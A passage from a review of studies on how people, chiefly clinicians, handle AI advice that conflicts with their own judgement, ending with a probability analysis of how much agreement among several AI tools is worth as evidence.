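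Some students came across a different pattern while trying to explain the AI's answer. Seven found both a rule behind the AI's suggestion and a solution of their own. Four of those kept their own solution because it was simpler and fitted the earlier puzzles, and three chose the AI's after comparing their own confidence with the AI's stated accuracy.

### What a wrong suggestion does to accuracy

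In the first two studies, the AI's suggestion counted as a possible solution, so accepting it was not a mistake. The third study, with 163 people, included a suggestion that fitted no pattern. Everyone was told that their third answer was wrong, and then saw one of three suggestions, or none, for the fourth puzzle. The "coherent" suggestion followed a rising pattern from an earlier puzzle, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. The "incoherent" one was the suggestion from the first two studies, and the "absurd" one was the same except that 48 replaced 40. The acceptance counts below are again derived from the published odds ratios.

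| Suggestion | Completed sequence | Accepted | Accepted without an explanation | Right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 90% | 75 s |
| Coherent | 4, 12, 16, 28, 44 | 19 of 40 | 5 | 90% | 88 s |
| Incoherent | 4, 12, 40, 28, 36 | 10 of 43 | 8 | 100% | 107 s |
| Absurd | 4, 12, 48, 28, 36 | 12 of 40 | 12 | 65% | 118 s |

The absurd suggestion reduced accuracy from 90% to 65%. Of the 14 people who saw it and got the puzzle wrong, 12 had accepted it and 2 had made their own mistakes. The 28 people who rejected it were about as accurate as those who had seen no suggestion, so it slowed them down but apparently didn't make them less accurate.

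IESEG's *Are we more likely to believe AI when it is wrong?*, a summary from the business school where di Prisco works, reports that blind reliance is even stronger when the output is clearly wrong or absurd. The evidence for this is weak. Twelve people accepted the absurd suggestion without an explanation, compared with five for the coherent one. This difference was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for personal characteristics (p = 0.062 before and 0.024 after). Since the absurd sequence has no valid explanation, everyone who accepted it had to count as unengaged. Overall, people accepted the absurd suggestion less often than the coherent one (30% against 48%), although this difference was not significant.

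Still, a striking share of the group, almost a third, adopted an answer that made no sense. But because all 163 people had received the bad news, we cannot tell from the study whether a failed frame made them more likely to do so.

### How physicians monitor themselves and the system

An earlier study, *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions?* (Jussupow, Spohrer and colleagues, 2021), examined similar conflicts in a more realistic task. In it, 47 medical students and recently qualified physicians thought aloud as they decided from lung scans whether patients had chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). Each participant worked through three cases. The first included only the scan. The other two also included a table of measurements and a recommendation of "COPD" or "NO COPD", supposedly from an AI. The researchers told participants that the recommendations were 90% accurate, but gave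 each participant one correct and one incorrect recommendation. The scan and the measurements always pointed to the correct diagnosis.

Participants were right in 77% of cases without the AI, 90% with correct advice and 55% with wrong advice. Of the 44 who noticed the wrong advice, 36 had first formed the correct view, and the totals imply that at least 12 of them gave it up. The share who kept a right answer when the AI was wrong (RSR) was therefore at most 0.67. The benefit of correct advice is less certain than the harm of wrong advice, because it was only marginally significant and could have come partly from the table of measurements, which participants did not have in the case without the AI.

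To explain these results, Jussupow and colleagues looked at how participants kept track of their own thinking. In self-monitoring, people judge how well they are reasoning, and in system-monitoring, they judge how well the system is doing. The researchers identified six ways participants handled advice that contradicted their first view.

| Pattern | What the physician considers | When it leads to a wrong diagnosis |
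|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the AI | Confidence in their own ability | Their first view is wrong |
| Favouring the AI | Belief in the system's ability | The AI is wrong |
| Self-justification | The evidence behind their first view | Their first view is wrong |
| Supporting the AI | Evidence that fits the AI's advice | The AI is wrong |
| Explaining away | Reasons why the AI might have failed | Their first view is wrong |
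| Active consideration | The evidence for both sides | Seldom, according to the researchers |

In the first two patterns, people compare general beliefs instead of going back to the patient's data. One participant had correctly worked out from the scan and measurements that the patient had COPD, but the AI disagreed. She wondered how accurate she and the tool were, and said she would ask an expert in a real clinic. Although she could have checked the scan again, she chose the AI's wrong answer. She later told an interviewer that she had asked herself, "who's right now, me or the tool?" People who favoured the AI in this way reported the lowest confidence in their decisions, with an average rating of 1.81.

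Self-monitoring can also fail when people do return to the data. In self-justification, they repeat the steps that led to their first view and usually reach the same conclusion, because they reuse the evidence they started with and overlook anything that supports the AI.

System-monitoring has a similar weakness. One participant saw several signs of COPD before noticing that the AI had recommended "NO COPD". Like the students who pivoted, he looked for a way in which the AI could be right, and he settled on emphysema, a form of lung damage that often accompanies COPD but does not prove it. This let him acknowledge that the lungs looked unhealthy without contradicting the AI, but in practice the patient might have gone without treatment for COPD.

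Another participant rejected wrong advice because she thought a single lung density value had misled the AI. She was right to reject it, but her reason was wrong. The measurement was consistent with the correct diagnosis, and the AI's advice was a mock-up that did not depend on the measurements. If the advice had been correct, the same kind of argument, which Klein's team would call a knowledge shield, would have let her keep a wrong diagnosis.

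People who explained the advice away were about as confident as those who weighed both sides (3.34 vs. 3.30) but more satisfied (4.13 vs. 3.58). This fits Weick's claim that people settle for a plausible account.

In active consideration, people check their own reasoning and the system's against the same data. One participant deliberately formed her view before considering the AI's wrong advice. When the two conflicted, she went through the scan again, acknowledged the features that looked less serious than in her previous patient, and concluded that the lung still did not look normal. Jussupow and colleagues argue that only this pattern works well with both correct and incorrect advice. But they derived the patterns from the same transcripts whose outcomes they wanted to explain, and more capable participants may have been more likely to consider both sides. Testing the claim would require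 teaching some physicians to reason this way and comparing their accuracy with that of others.

Self-justification, supporting the AI and explaining away all take effort, so they would count as engaged responses in the everyday sense. But each leads to the right answer only if the person happens to be defending the right side. Getting people to think for longer may therefore achieve little if they spend the extra time on only one side.

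Some participants never noticed a conflict. They read the AI's recommendation first and built their view of the scan around it, so wrong advice seemed to confirm what they saw. The four responses don't cover these participants, because they had not formed a view of their own for the output to contradict.

The researchers also tested 12 radiologists with an average of nine years' experience. Their accuracy was 83% without the AI, 83% with correct advice and 67% with wrong advice, which was not significantly different from the less experienced group's accuracy. None of them based their view on the AI's recommendation, but they ignored correct advice more often than the less experienced group did. Experience might explain this, but so might the order in which they saw the information. Eight of the 12 saw the recommendation only after the scan and measurements, and a separate group of 21 novices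 who used that order also ignored the AI more often.

Jussupow and colleagues estimate that the 47 participants in the main experiment would have been right 87% of the time if the AI had been 90% accurate. That is well above the 77% they achieved alone, but below the 90% they would have achieved by always following the AI. The estimate assumes that people would react to rare errors as they did in the experiment, where half of the AI's recommendations were wrong. The estimate gives little support to the researchers' view that physicians and AI together are better than automation alone, at least for novices on clear-cut cases like these.

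### From puzzles to real work

Di Prisco and Dello Russo suggest that people may be most open to AI advice when it is least reliable. Rare events can overturn a person's understanding of a situation, and AI systems may also do badly on these events because their training data contain few examples. This is plausible, but the experiments did not test it, since the researchers decided who received bad news and what the AI suggested.

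The false feedback also makes the participants look less reasonable than they were. Their understanding was sound, and they doubted it only because the researchers had misled them. In real work, an unexpected failure is often a sign that the person has misunderstood something, so it is sensible to pay more attention to other sources.

Accepting the suggestion may have been sensible too, given that participants believed the AI was 70% accurate. Suppose a person's own answer is right with probability *p*, and the person and the AI make errors independently. The probability that only the AI is right is 0.7 × (1 − *p*), and that only the person is right is 0.3 × *p*. If the two disagree, the AI's answer is more likely to be right whenever *p* is below 0.7. Someone who had solved all three earlier puzzles had good reason to put *p* above 0.7. Someone who seemed to have solved two out of three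 might put it at about 0.67 and choose the AI's answer.

The bonus scheme in the first study makes this less clear. Participants expected to lose half the bonus for a correct answer they couldn't explain, so choosing an unexplained AI answer made financial sense only if *p* was below about 0.54. The suggestion also looked odd, which was a reason to think the AI was less reliable than usual on this puzzle. So some acceptances were probably mistakes and others were reasonable bets, but the label "unengaged acceptance" covers both.

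People often follow wrong advice even in larger experiments that don't use false feedback. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people reasoning questions based on a test in which a tempting first answer is usually wrong. Some could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set up to answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly. In the first of three experiments, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without a chatbot when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even after errors.

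Shaw and Nave attribute this to "cognitive surrender", in which people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. But someone who tries hard to check an answer, fails to find the flaw and then accepts it would produce the same pattern of accuracy, as the students who thought aloud show. People did seem to scrutinize answers more when they had a reason to be accurate. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that they then rejected 42% of the faulty advice, up from 20%. It also quotes Shaw's caution that structured puzzles do not give a complete picture of how people use AI elsewhere.

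In other tasks too, people agree with the AI less often when they check the evidence. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, participants agreed with the AI in 50% of trials when they used the underlying evidence and 64% when they did not. They may have checked when they already had doubts, so checking did not necessarily make them more sceptical.

The four responses also leave out the option of not deciding. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could always decline. The researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. People with access to the AI almost stopped declining, even when the advice appeared without their asking. They were right about a third as often as people without the AI,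 but nearly twice as confident. Rewards for accuracy and penalties for errors made them decline more often, though still much less often than people without the AI.

Feeling unsure may matter more in hospitals than in puzzles, because an unsure physician can order another test or ask a colleague. In Jussupow and colleagues' study, about half of the participants who favoured the AI said they would have liked to consult a human expert. Participants could not do so in the experiment, and they had to choose immediately between two diagnoses. In a real clinic, some of those who gave in to wrong advice might have reached the right diagnosis if they still felt unsure enough to ask.

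Di Prisco and Dello Russo expect the opposite bias in their own results, because they think people at work may accept more contradictory advice than their participants did. Decisions about hiring or investment leave more room to reinterpret an odd suggestion until it seems reasonable than checking whether a number fits a pattern does. The physician who changed COPD to emphysema shows how this can happen, but neither study measured how often it happens when people can also ask for help.

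## How professionals handle AI results that differ from their judgement

In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) studied how doctors in three radiology departments at a large US teaching hospital respond when an AI tool disagrees with them. Over ten months, they observed 40 radiologists for more than 500 hours, recorded over 1,000 cases and held 33 interviews. Di Prisco and Dello Russo took their distinction between engaged and unengaged responses from this study.

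One department diagnosed lung cancer, one diagnosed breast cancer, and one assessed children's "bone age", a measure of how mature the skeleton is. Each had its own AI tool, and radiologists looked at its result only after forming their own judgement. All three tools used neural networks, had done about as well as radiologists in published tests, and gave no reasons for their results. In all three departments, the tool and the radiologist disagreed in most of the cases the researchers observed. But only the lung radiologists regularly changed their diagnoses as a result.

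### What the radiologists did

Lung radiologists search CT scans for nodules, small growths that may be cancerous. This is hard because a scan can show hundreds of small white spots that are only blood vessels or bone. The AI tool circled the spots it classified as nodules, often including some the radiologist had not picked out. The radiologist then zoomed in on each one, scrolled through the neighbouring slices of the scan, changed the contrast and looked at the patient's earlier scans. Lebovitz and colleagues call these steps "AI interrogation practices". One doctor checked three circled spots he had not expected, rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. Another quickly recognised two circled spots as normal bone.

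Breast radiologists also saw the tool's marks on the image, but usually dismissed them after a brief look. Many were on scars or other areas they had already judged harmless. The radiologists also disregarded the tool when it left a worrying area unmarked. One said she could not cancel a biopsy just because the tool had found nothing.

Radiologists assess bone age by comparing an X-ray of the child's hand with a textbook that has one standard image for each year of age. The AI tool gave an age in years and months. In one case, a radiologist estimated a boy's bone age at between 8 and 9, while the tool's estimate was close to 10. She said she would try to find out why they differed, looked again at the same X-ray and textbook, and kept her estimate.

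### Why only the lung radiologists used their tool

Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that the difference depended on whether the tool reduced the radiologists' uncertainty, how much time they had, and how much they could check with their other technology.

| | Lung cancer | Breast cancer | Bone age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main difficulty | Finding every nodule | Telling harmless areas from cancer | Few difficulties |
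| Tool's output | Circles around possible nodules | Marks on suspicious areas | An age in years and months |
| Means of checking | Detailed CT slices, contrast settings, earlier scans | Mammograms, earlier images, sometimes ultrasound | One X-ray and a textbook |
| Workload | Heavy | Over 100 patients a day, under three minutes each | Seven or eight assessments a day, among 40–50 other diagnoses |
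| Usual response | Checked the marks and often changed the diagnosis | Looked briefly and ignored them | Looked again and kept the estimate |

The lung tool helped radiologists with the part of their work they found hardest, which was spotting nodules. They worried most about missing one, and the tool circled places to look. They could then judge each spot by fairly clear criteria, such as whether it was larger than five millimetres or had grown since the last scan, without needing to know why the tool had circled it.

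Breast radiologists found it harder to decide whether an abnormality was cancer than to find it. When the AI marked an area without giving a reason, the mark didn't help them decide and gave them another area to worry about. The bone-age tool contradicted the judgement of the radiologists who used it, without pointing to anything they had missed. They wondered whether it relied on the wrist bones, which some of them considered less informative than the fingers, but they had no way to find out. Its developers could have provided a map of the areas that most affected each estimate, but the hospital's version did not include one.

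Checking AI results also takes time. Doctors normally ask colleagues for a second opinion only when they are unsure, but these tools gave one on every case. Lung radiologists thought the extra work was worthwhile because the tool occasionally found something real they had missed. Breast radiologists disagreed after years of unhelpful marks. Both views could reinforce themselves, since radiologists who rarely examine the marks will rarely find a useful one.

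The study cannot separate the three reasons because the departments differed in all of them at once. It also has no long-term patient outcomes, so it can't show whether the breast radiologists were wrong to ignore their tool. In one case, a radiologist called a patient back because of an area the tool had not marked, and a colleague judged the area benign after further imaging. Following the tool might have spared the patient that imaging, but nobody knew yet whether the area would turn out to be harmless.

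The evidence for unengaged acceptance is weaker than for unengaged refusal. Lebovitz and colleagues say that radiologists in the breast and bone-age departments either ignored the AI or accepted it without much thought, but the cases they describe show people ignoring it. The word "unengaged" also doesn't fit every case. The radiologist who tried to find out why the tool had put the boy close to 10 was engaged in the everyday sense, but she had nothing new to examine.

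### Kinds of agreement and disagreement in intensive care

Choosing a treatment involves more options than deciding whether to accept a diagnosis. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026) studied treatment decisions for sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors may give fluids, drugs that raise blood pressure (vasopressors), or drugs that remove excess fluid (diuretics), and guidelines often do not settle which is best.

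The researchers first joined six care teams on their morning rounds in four hospitals. They then asked 25 clinical fellows, doctors in the last stage of specialist training, to think aloud over a video call about four complex cases from real patient records. Each fellow had an AI display for all but one of the cases. The seven displays drew on data from the 100 most similar patients in a hospital database. Depending on the display, fellows saw the patient's unusual features, a risk score, the treatments other clinicians had chosen, or a recommended treatment.

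The researchers identified eleven ways in which this information affected the fellows' reasoning. Seven of them bear directly on agreement and disagreement.

| Pattern | What the fellow did |
|---|---|
| Confirmation | Became more confident because the AI supported an existing view |
| Acceptance | Adopted the AI's plan before having one of their own |
| Justified rejection | Disagreed, and developed their own reasoning while explaining why |
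| Adaptation | Changed the AI's plan, for example by delaying a drug |
| Second-guessing | Doubted their own plan because of the AI's information |
| Inspiration | Found the output surprising and formed a new line of reasoning |
| Resolving contradictions | Looked for evidence to settle conflicting signs about the patient |

Fellows seldom accepted a plan that went against their own assessment, and did so only after the AI's output had led them to change it. This differs from the puzzle experiments, in which many people accepted answers they could not explain. But the fellows were experts, and thinking aloud may have encouraged them to look for reasons.

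Surprising information could also lead to a plan that matched neither the AI output nor the clinician's initial plan. One fellow saw a display indicating that a patient would do best if doctors stopped both fluids and vasopressors. The fellow was confused at first, then guessed that a sedative was causing the low blood pressure, and decided to give some fluids anyway and stop treatment if the patient improved. In Klein's terms, the fellow abandoned the original frame because of the output but came up with the new one independently.

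Merely mentioning an option could have a large effect. For Richard, a patient in the study, 12 of the 19 fellows with an AI display considered diuretics, compared with one of the six without. Nine of those 12 prescribed them. A display that mentions a good option helps if the doctor has overlooked it, but it could presumably draw attention to a poor option just as easily.

Other clinicians' choices sometimes persuaded fellows too. In four cases, fellows dropped a plan after learning that few others had chosen it for similar patients. One had wanted to stop fluids and give diuretics, then noticed that "pretty much nobody did that". Other fellows dismissed the majority's choice, arguing that many clinicians are too quick to intervene. Either group could be right, because a treatment's popularity does not show that it works.

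The clearest example of checking an AI result involved a patient called Deborah. The AI flagged a history of heart valve disease, which is a reason to limit fluids, but her latest heart scan showed no such disease. Four of the five fellows who saw the flag looked for further evidence, which led them to conclude that she could tolerate more fluid. By comparison, none of the six who had no AI display gave her more than a litre.

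Nobody can tell whether these decisions were better, since the cases had no agreed right answer and the fellows were not treating the patients. Only five or six fellows saw each combination of case and display, so the counts are evidence that a pattern exists but weaker evidence of how common it is.

### Looking again

Deborah's case fits a wider pattern. *Task-Technology Fit of Artificial Intelligence-based clinical decision support systems* (Parsons, Zuiderwijk and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 21 qualitative studies of clinicians using AI tools, excluding tools that analyse images or text. Clinicians most often used an AI output to adjust their confidence, taking it either as support for their view or as a reason to reconsider. In some studies, disagreement led clinicians to gather more information rather than directly changing their decision. They consulted colleagues in four studies and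 read the patient's records in two. Some also ordered tests, examined the patient or increased monitoring.

A senior doctor who treated diabetes in Singapore described looking up parts of a patient's history that the tool lacked, then spelling out the reasons for a different plan. The doctor felt more confident afterwards. This could reflect careful checking, but it also resembles the self-justification that Jussupow and colleagues observed. Looking again tests a plan only if the person might find something that would change it.

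Clinicians sometimes dismissed the AI outright when its output was far from their own assessment, seemed illogical, fell outside normal practice or did not account for something important about the patient. In an earlier sepsis study by Sivaraman's group, which the review includes, a doctor compared a very small recommended dose of fluid to "sprinkling water on her".

Only eight of the review's 21 studies involved tools already in clinical use, and the others used test cases or mock-ups. One researcher coded all the findings, and only six studies support the point about gathering more information. The review therefore shows that clinicians sometimes look again when an AI result differs from their judgement, but not how often.

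Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, asked HIV care staff in South Carolina what they would want from an AI decision-support tool. The 16 participants included four physicians, two nurse practitioners, three pharmacists, social workers and other staff. They thought aloud while using a mock-up that showed three patients at low, medium and high risk of viral failure (when treatment no longer controls the virus), and were then interviewed.

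Participants who prescribed drugs or gave clinical support first looked for the amount of virus in the blood and the number of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV attacks. These familiar measurements served as anchors in Klein's sense. Staff also used information that a tool might lack, such as whether a patient was homeless and so might have nowhere to receive medicines. One participant saw little use in a risk score because the viral measurements already indicated the risk, but wanted to know what to do about it. If the tool attributed part of the risk to homelessness, for example, a social worker could try to find the patient housing.

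Another participant said they would open the explanation only if the AI's risk rating differed from their own. This seems a sensible way to save time, but it would leave errors undetected whenever the person and the AI made the same mistake. The evidence is also limited to one person's comment about a static mock-up with illustrative risk levels.

### Three rules for disagreement

Several philosophers have proposed general rules for what clinicians should do when an AI disagrees with them. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) groups these proposals into three kinds: defer to the AI, overrule it, or ask another human.

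They test the rules on an imaginary case. A 75-year-old patient has a small blood clot in the lung, kidney disease and a history of bleeding. An AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners. Dr Parker would rather monitor the patient closely without giving drugs, partly because the patient is stable and worried about bleeding. The system's recommendations have generally been about as good as those of human clinicians.

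The argument for deferring to AI is that a doctor who wants to be right should follow the more reliable source, which some philosophers think will be AI. Others make the weaker argument that deferring is reasonable because an AI was probably trained on the opinions of several experts. Pozzi and colleagues reply that claims about AI outperforming doctors are often inflated, and that accuracy is only one consideration in choosing a treatment. Dr Parker also knows things about the patient that the system may not have data on. Treating the AI as an authority would mean setting that evidence aside instead of weighing it with the AI's output.

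The second rule rests on the idea that people should remain in control of important decisions and responsible for them. The laws and guidelines that express this idea, including the EU's AI Act, mostly require that people be able to overrule an AI, but do not specify when they should. Pozzi and colleagues warn that overruling can also cause harm and could waste the benefit of having the system.

The third rule, which Kempt and Nagel proposed for diagnoses, requires a second doctor's opinion whenever the first doctor disagrees with the AI. Two doctors can exchange reasons and share responsibility, which a doctor and an AI cannot do in the same way. However, a second opinion takes time that a patient with a clot may not have, and the second doctor might recommend a third treatment. The rule also provides no check when the first doctor and the AI agree, although both may be wrong.

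*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* gives an idea of how much the choice of rule can matter. In 499 cases, the AI's diagnosis conflicted with the clinician's first diagnosis. Clinicians accepted the AI's diagnosis in 395 of these cases and rejected it in 104. They were right in 379 of the acceptances and 33 of the rejections, or 83% of all conflicts. Always keeping their first diagnosis would have given at most 46 right answers, or 9%. Always deferring to the AI would have given between 76% and 90%, depending on how often the AI was right in the 71 rejections that ended in a wrong diagnosis. Always overruling the AI would therefore have been much worse than letting clinicians decide, while always deferring might have been better or worse. But the clinicians were diagnosing from images with a highly accurate AI, which is much simpler than choosing a treatment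 for Dr Parker's patient.

Pozzi and colleagues argue that the right response depends on the source of the disagreement, and they distinguish three:

- **Evidence.** Dr Parker has seen and spoken to the patient, while the AI may have little more than the scan.
- **The weight of the evidence.** Both may know about the earlier bleeding, but differ on how much it matters.
- **Values.** Both may want to avoid risk, but one recommendation guards against the clot and the other against bleeding.

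These might call for different responses. If the AI lacks evidence, Dr Parker can consider whether that evidence would change its recommendation. A specialist could help judge how much weight to give the earlier bleeding. If the disagreement is about which risk to take, the patient's preference matters. But *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, a legal analysis, cautions that patients cannot reasonably settle a dispute between a doctor and an AI if they are unable to assess either.

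To sort a disagreement by type, a doctor has to know what it is about. The bone-age radiologists could not tell whether their tool relied on the wrist bones, which might have been a good reason to reject its estimate. The lung radiologists managed without an explanation because they could inspect the disputed spot. Sorting disagreements by type therefore works best where people can check the AI's evidence, and helps less with an opaque recommendation that combines many facts.

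Pozzi and colleagues also suggest that Dr Parker might compromise by giving a short course of blood thinners. They see this as a way to learn from the disagreement without treating either side as the authority. However, a compromise is not automatically safer. If the clot needs no treatment, even a short course puts the patient at needless risk of bleeding, and if it needs full treatment, a short course may not be enough. The disagreement is a good reason to reconsider the plan, but there must also be a medical reason to choose the short course.

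### Responsibility and professional identity

The radiologists wanted a judgement they could defend as well as one that was right. One asked how she could trust a machine so much when "you're still responsible". A bone-age radiologist said that if somebody asked her how she knew a child's bone age was 11 years and 8 months, she would have no answer. Her own estimate was less precise than the AI's, but she could justify it by pointing to the textbook.

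This fits Weick's view that people interpret events from a role and have to justify their interpretations to others. It also means that responsibility can make decisions less accurate, because professionals may choose a human estimate that is less accurate but easier to explain over an AI estimate that is right for reasons nobody can state.

Responsibility may also make professionals treat an AI's warning differently from its all-clear. If a breast radiologist sees a suspicious area that the AI does not flag, ordering a biopsy is easier to defend than trusting the AI and possibly missing a cancer. A negative AI result therefore does little to reassure a doctor who is already worried, even if the AI is often right.

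*Nothing works without the doctor* (Samhammer, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 14 kidney specialists, seven of them senior, who had just tested a tool that predicts complications after a transplant. The tool outperformed them, but their predictions did not improve when they could see its results. They said the treating physician was responsible for decisions and described experience and intuition as part of good judgement. One was willing to use the tool for confirmation or further input, but wanted to "stay with myself" throughout the decision. The same physician worried that young colleagues who relied on AI might not develop an instinct of their own.

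The physician's worry is reasonable, but experienced doctors may also trust their instinct too much. In the ear-image study, professors accepted the AI's diagnosis in 66% of conflicts, senior residents in 84% and junior residents in 80%. Professors were right in 42% of their rejections, senior residents in 47% and junior residents in 17%. The professors rejected the AI more often than the senior residents but were not clearly better at choosing when to do so, although the numbers of rejections were small.

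*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* reports something similar for Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. Examiners disregarded correct AI indications in nearly 16% of cases, and experienced examiners were especially reluctant to follow them. They were also more confident than less experienced examiners, whether or not the AI was right. A preference for their own expertise could explain their reluctance, but the study did not measure professional identity directly.

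The same output can affect people differently depending on their position. In the HIV study, staff who prescribed drugs tended to see AI as a question of authority and liability, while support staff talked more about workflow and coordinating care. A nurse in one study that Parsons and colleagues reviewed thought an AI tool could help nurses justify keeping patients in hospital when doctors wanted to send them home. An output that challenged the doctor's judgement would then help the nurse argue with someone more senior.

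Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that doctors might examine AI results more carefully if they had to explain why they overruled them. But if only overruling required an explanation, accepting the AI result would become the easier choice. Requiring reasons in both cases would avoid this imbalance, but it would take more time, and the breast radiologists were already short of it.

### How patients judge a doctor whom an AI contradicts

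Doctors may also worry about how a disagreement looks to patients. *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease* reports that several heart specialists and patients wanted clinicians to check AI results and overrule them when necessary. Patients said their trust depended partly on the clinician's experience and continued oversight. This suggests they would support a doctor who disagreed with an AI for good reasons.

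In an experiment reported in *When AI Disagrees* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 135 participants had an online stress-management session with "Dr Alex", a language model playing a human doctor. Dr Alex recommended cognitive behavioural therapy, a common form of talking therapy, and offered to consult an AI assistant, which either agreed or disagreed. Disagreement made participants more aware of medical uncertainty, which in turn lowered their trust in the doctor. Agreement made the recommendation more credible but made the doctor seem lazier. Penn State's press release, *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors*, instead links perceived laziness to disagreement, which contradicts the paper's abstract.

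These effects depended on how human Dr Alex seemed. The experiment involved a single conversation about everyday stress, so it is weak evidence about patients who have known their doctor for years or who face a serious diagnosis. Lower trust is not necessarily a mistake, because patients are right to become less sure when an AI's disagreement is a real sign that the diagnosis is uncertain.

General information about agreement may matter less. In *Is AI Agreement Reassuring?*, 415 participants viewed an online profile stating that a doctor's diagnoses agreed 90% of the time with either an AI or human experts. Overall, neither statement significantly affected the doctor's credibility or participants' intention to visit. The results may differ because an average on a profile is much less personal than a disagreement over one's own treatment.

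The paper on the Dr Alex experiment suggests that doctors present disagreement gently, for instance by telling the patient that a tool has highlighted some points worth exploring together. It also recommends explaining why the AI might differ, such as when its data come mostly from people unlike the patient. This approach may preserve trust, but the experiment did not test it. A gentle description could also hide a serious disagreement. Pozzi and colleagues think that disagreement over treatment can create a duty to be open with the patient. Dr Parker's patient would have good reason to want to know that the system recommended blood thinners.

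### Outside medicine

Lebovitz and colleagues expect their findings to matter for judges, personnel managers and military officers, who also make decisions with serious consequences. But their study covered only radiologists, and the ability to check an AI's results may differ a lot between professions. A lung radiologist can inspect the spot that an AI has circled, while a manager has no comparable way to check a prediction that a job applicant will perform badly.

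Pozzi and colleagues give an example from outside medicine of harm after a person overruled a machine. In 2015, someone overrode a computerised safety system on the Smiler rollercoaster at Alton Towers, a British theme park, and the crash that followed seriously injured five people. Keeping a human in control therefore does not guarantee safety. But the case involved a safety system rather than an AI recommendation, and we cannot tell from a single accident how often people are right to overrule a machine. Pozzi and colleagues found little documentation of similar accidents in medicine, and note that researchers have paid much more attention to harm from following AI than to people overruling correct AI decisions.

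## How much agreement and disagreement between systems is worth as evidence

Whether people should change their minds because several AI systems agree depends on how much evidence the agreement provides. For simple cases, probability theory gives an exact answer, which can serve as a standard for judging how people respond.

### Counting votes

Suppose several AI tools answer the same yes-or-no question. Yes and no are equally likely before any tool answers, and each tool is right with probability *p*. The tools' errors are independent, so one tool being wrong about a case doesn't change the probability that another is wrong.

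Now suppose that *a* tools say yes and *b* say no. If the true answer is yes, then *a* tools were right and *b* were wrong, which has probability *p*ᵃ(1 − *p*)ᵇ. If the true answer is no, the probability is (1 − *p*)ᵃ*p*ᵇ. Dividing the first by the second gives the odds that the answer is yes:

(*p* / (1 − *p*))ᵃ⁻ᵇ

The strength of the evidence depends only on the majority's lead, not on the number of tools. If each tool is right 70% of the time, each vote in that lead multiplies the odds that the majority is right by 7/3.

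| Vote | Lead | Chance that the majority is right | How often this vote occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–1 | 1 | 70% | 63% |
| 3–0 | 3 | 93% | 37% |
| 3–2 | 1 | 70% | 44% |
| 4–1 | 3 | 93% | 39% |
| 5–0 | 5 | 99% | 17% |

Overall, the majority is right in 78% of cases with three tools and 84% with five. But a person who sees a 2–1 or 3–2 split has no more evidence than a single tool would give.

A second tool helps only if the person has some further way to check the cases where the two disagree. Two such tools agree in 58% of cases, and are then right 84% of the time. In the other 42%, each is equally likely to be right. Someone who tossed a coin to settle each disagreement would be right 70% of the time overall, the same as with one tool. Using a reliable test instead would raise that to 91%.

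A tool that is right 90% of the time contributes odds of 9 to 1, while two agreeing tools that are each right 70% of the time together contribute about 5.4 to 1. If the more accurate tool contradicts the other two, it has a 62% chance of being right, although it is outvoted. The user's own judgement also counts as a vote, provided they formed it before seeing the outputs.

Some disagreement is normal even among good tools. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) calculate that with 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right in more than 99.999% of cases, yet at least two advisers dissent in about 61% of cases. A narrow split is still a reason for caution. With 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time, an 8–6 majority has an 84% chance of being right, the same as two such advisers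 who agree.

### When a tie is not a tie

The formula assumes that a tool's positive and negative results are equally reliable, which can be far from true, as the two knee tools show. When only RBfracture flagged fluid, the tools were split 1–1, but RBfracture was usually right, because BoneView missed so much fluid that a negative result from it was only weak evidence that there was none.

How common the condition is matters as well. Only 4.5% of the head scans that Järlevi and colleagues studied showed bleeding. The weakest of their three tools classified 95.6% of the scans correctly, but calling every scan normal would have been correct for 95.5%. When this tool flagged a bleed, it was right 51% of the time (108 of 213 flags).

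To update that 51% with a second tool's output, we need to know how often it flags patients with and without a bleed. One of the other tools flagged 64% of patients with bleeding and 2.5% of those without. If the two tools' errors were independent, the chance of bleeding would be 96% if both flagged the patient and 28% if only the first did. A doctor should not ignore a 28% chance of a brain bleed, so the safest action may differ from the most probable answer.

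### When systems share errors

Suppose a company sells the same model under three names. The three products always agree, and their answer is right 70% of the time. The formula would put the chance that the answer is right at 93%, or at 99% with five copies. Agreement here is not a diagnostic signal, because it occurs just as often when the AI is wrong as when it is right.

Real systems fall between this extreme and full independence. If three 70% models act as copies in half of all cases and independently in the other half, a unanimous answer is right 76% of the time. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) shows that, under a standard model of correlated votes, the accuracy of a three-vote majority falls steadily from 3*p*² − 2*p*³ to *p* as the correlation between errors rises from 0 to 1, where *p* is the accuracy of each vote.

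Models can share errors simply because some questions are harder than others. Sasahara and colleagues consider advisers who are right 89% of the time on half the questions and 51% on the rest, which averages 70%. If three such advisers answered each question independently, a unanimous answer would be right 88% of the time and a 2–1 majority 62%. If they were 70% accurate on every question, those figures would be 93% and 70%. Someone who knows only the average accuracy would therefore be overconfident in both cases.

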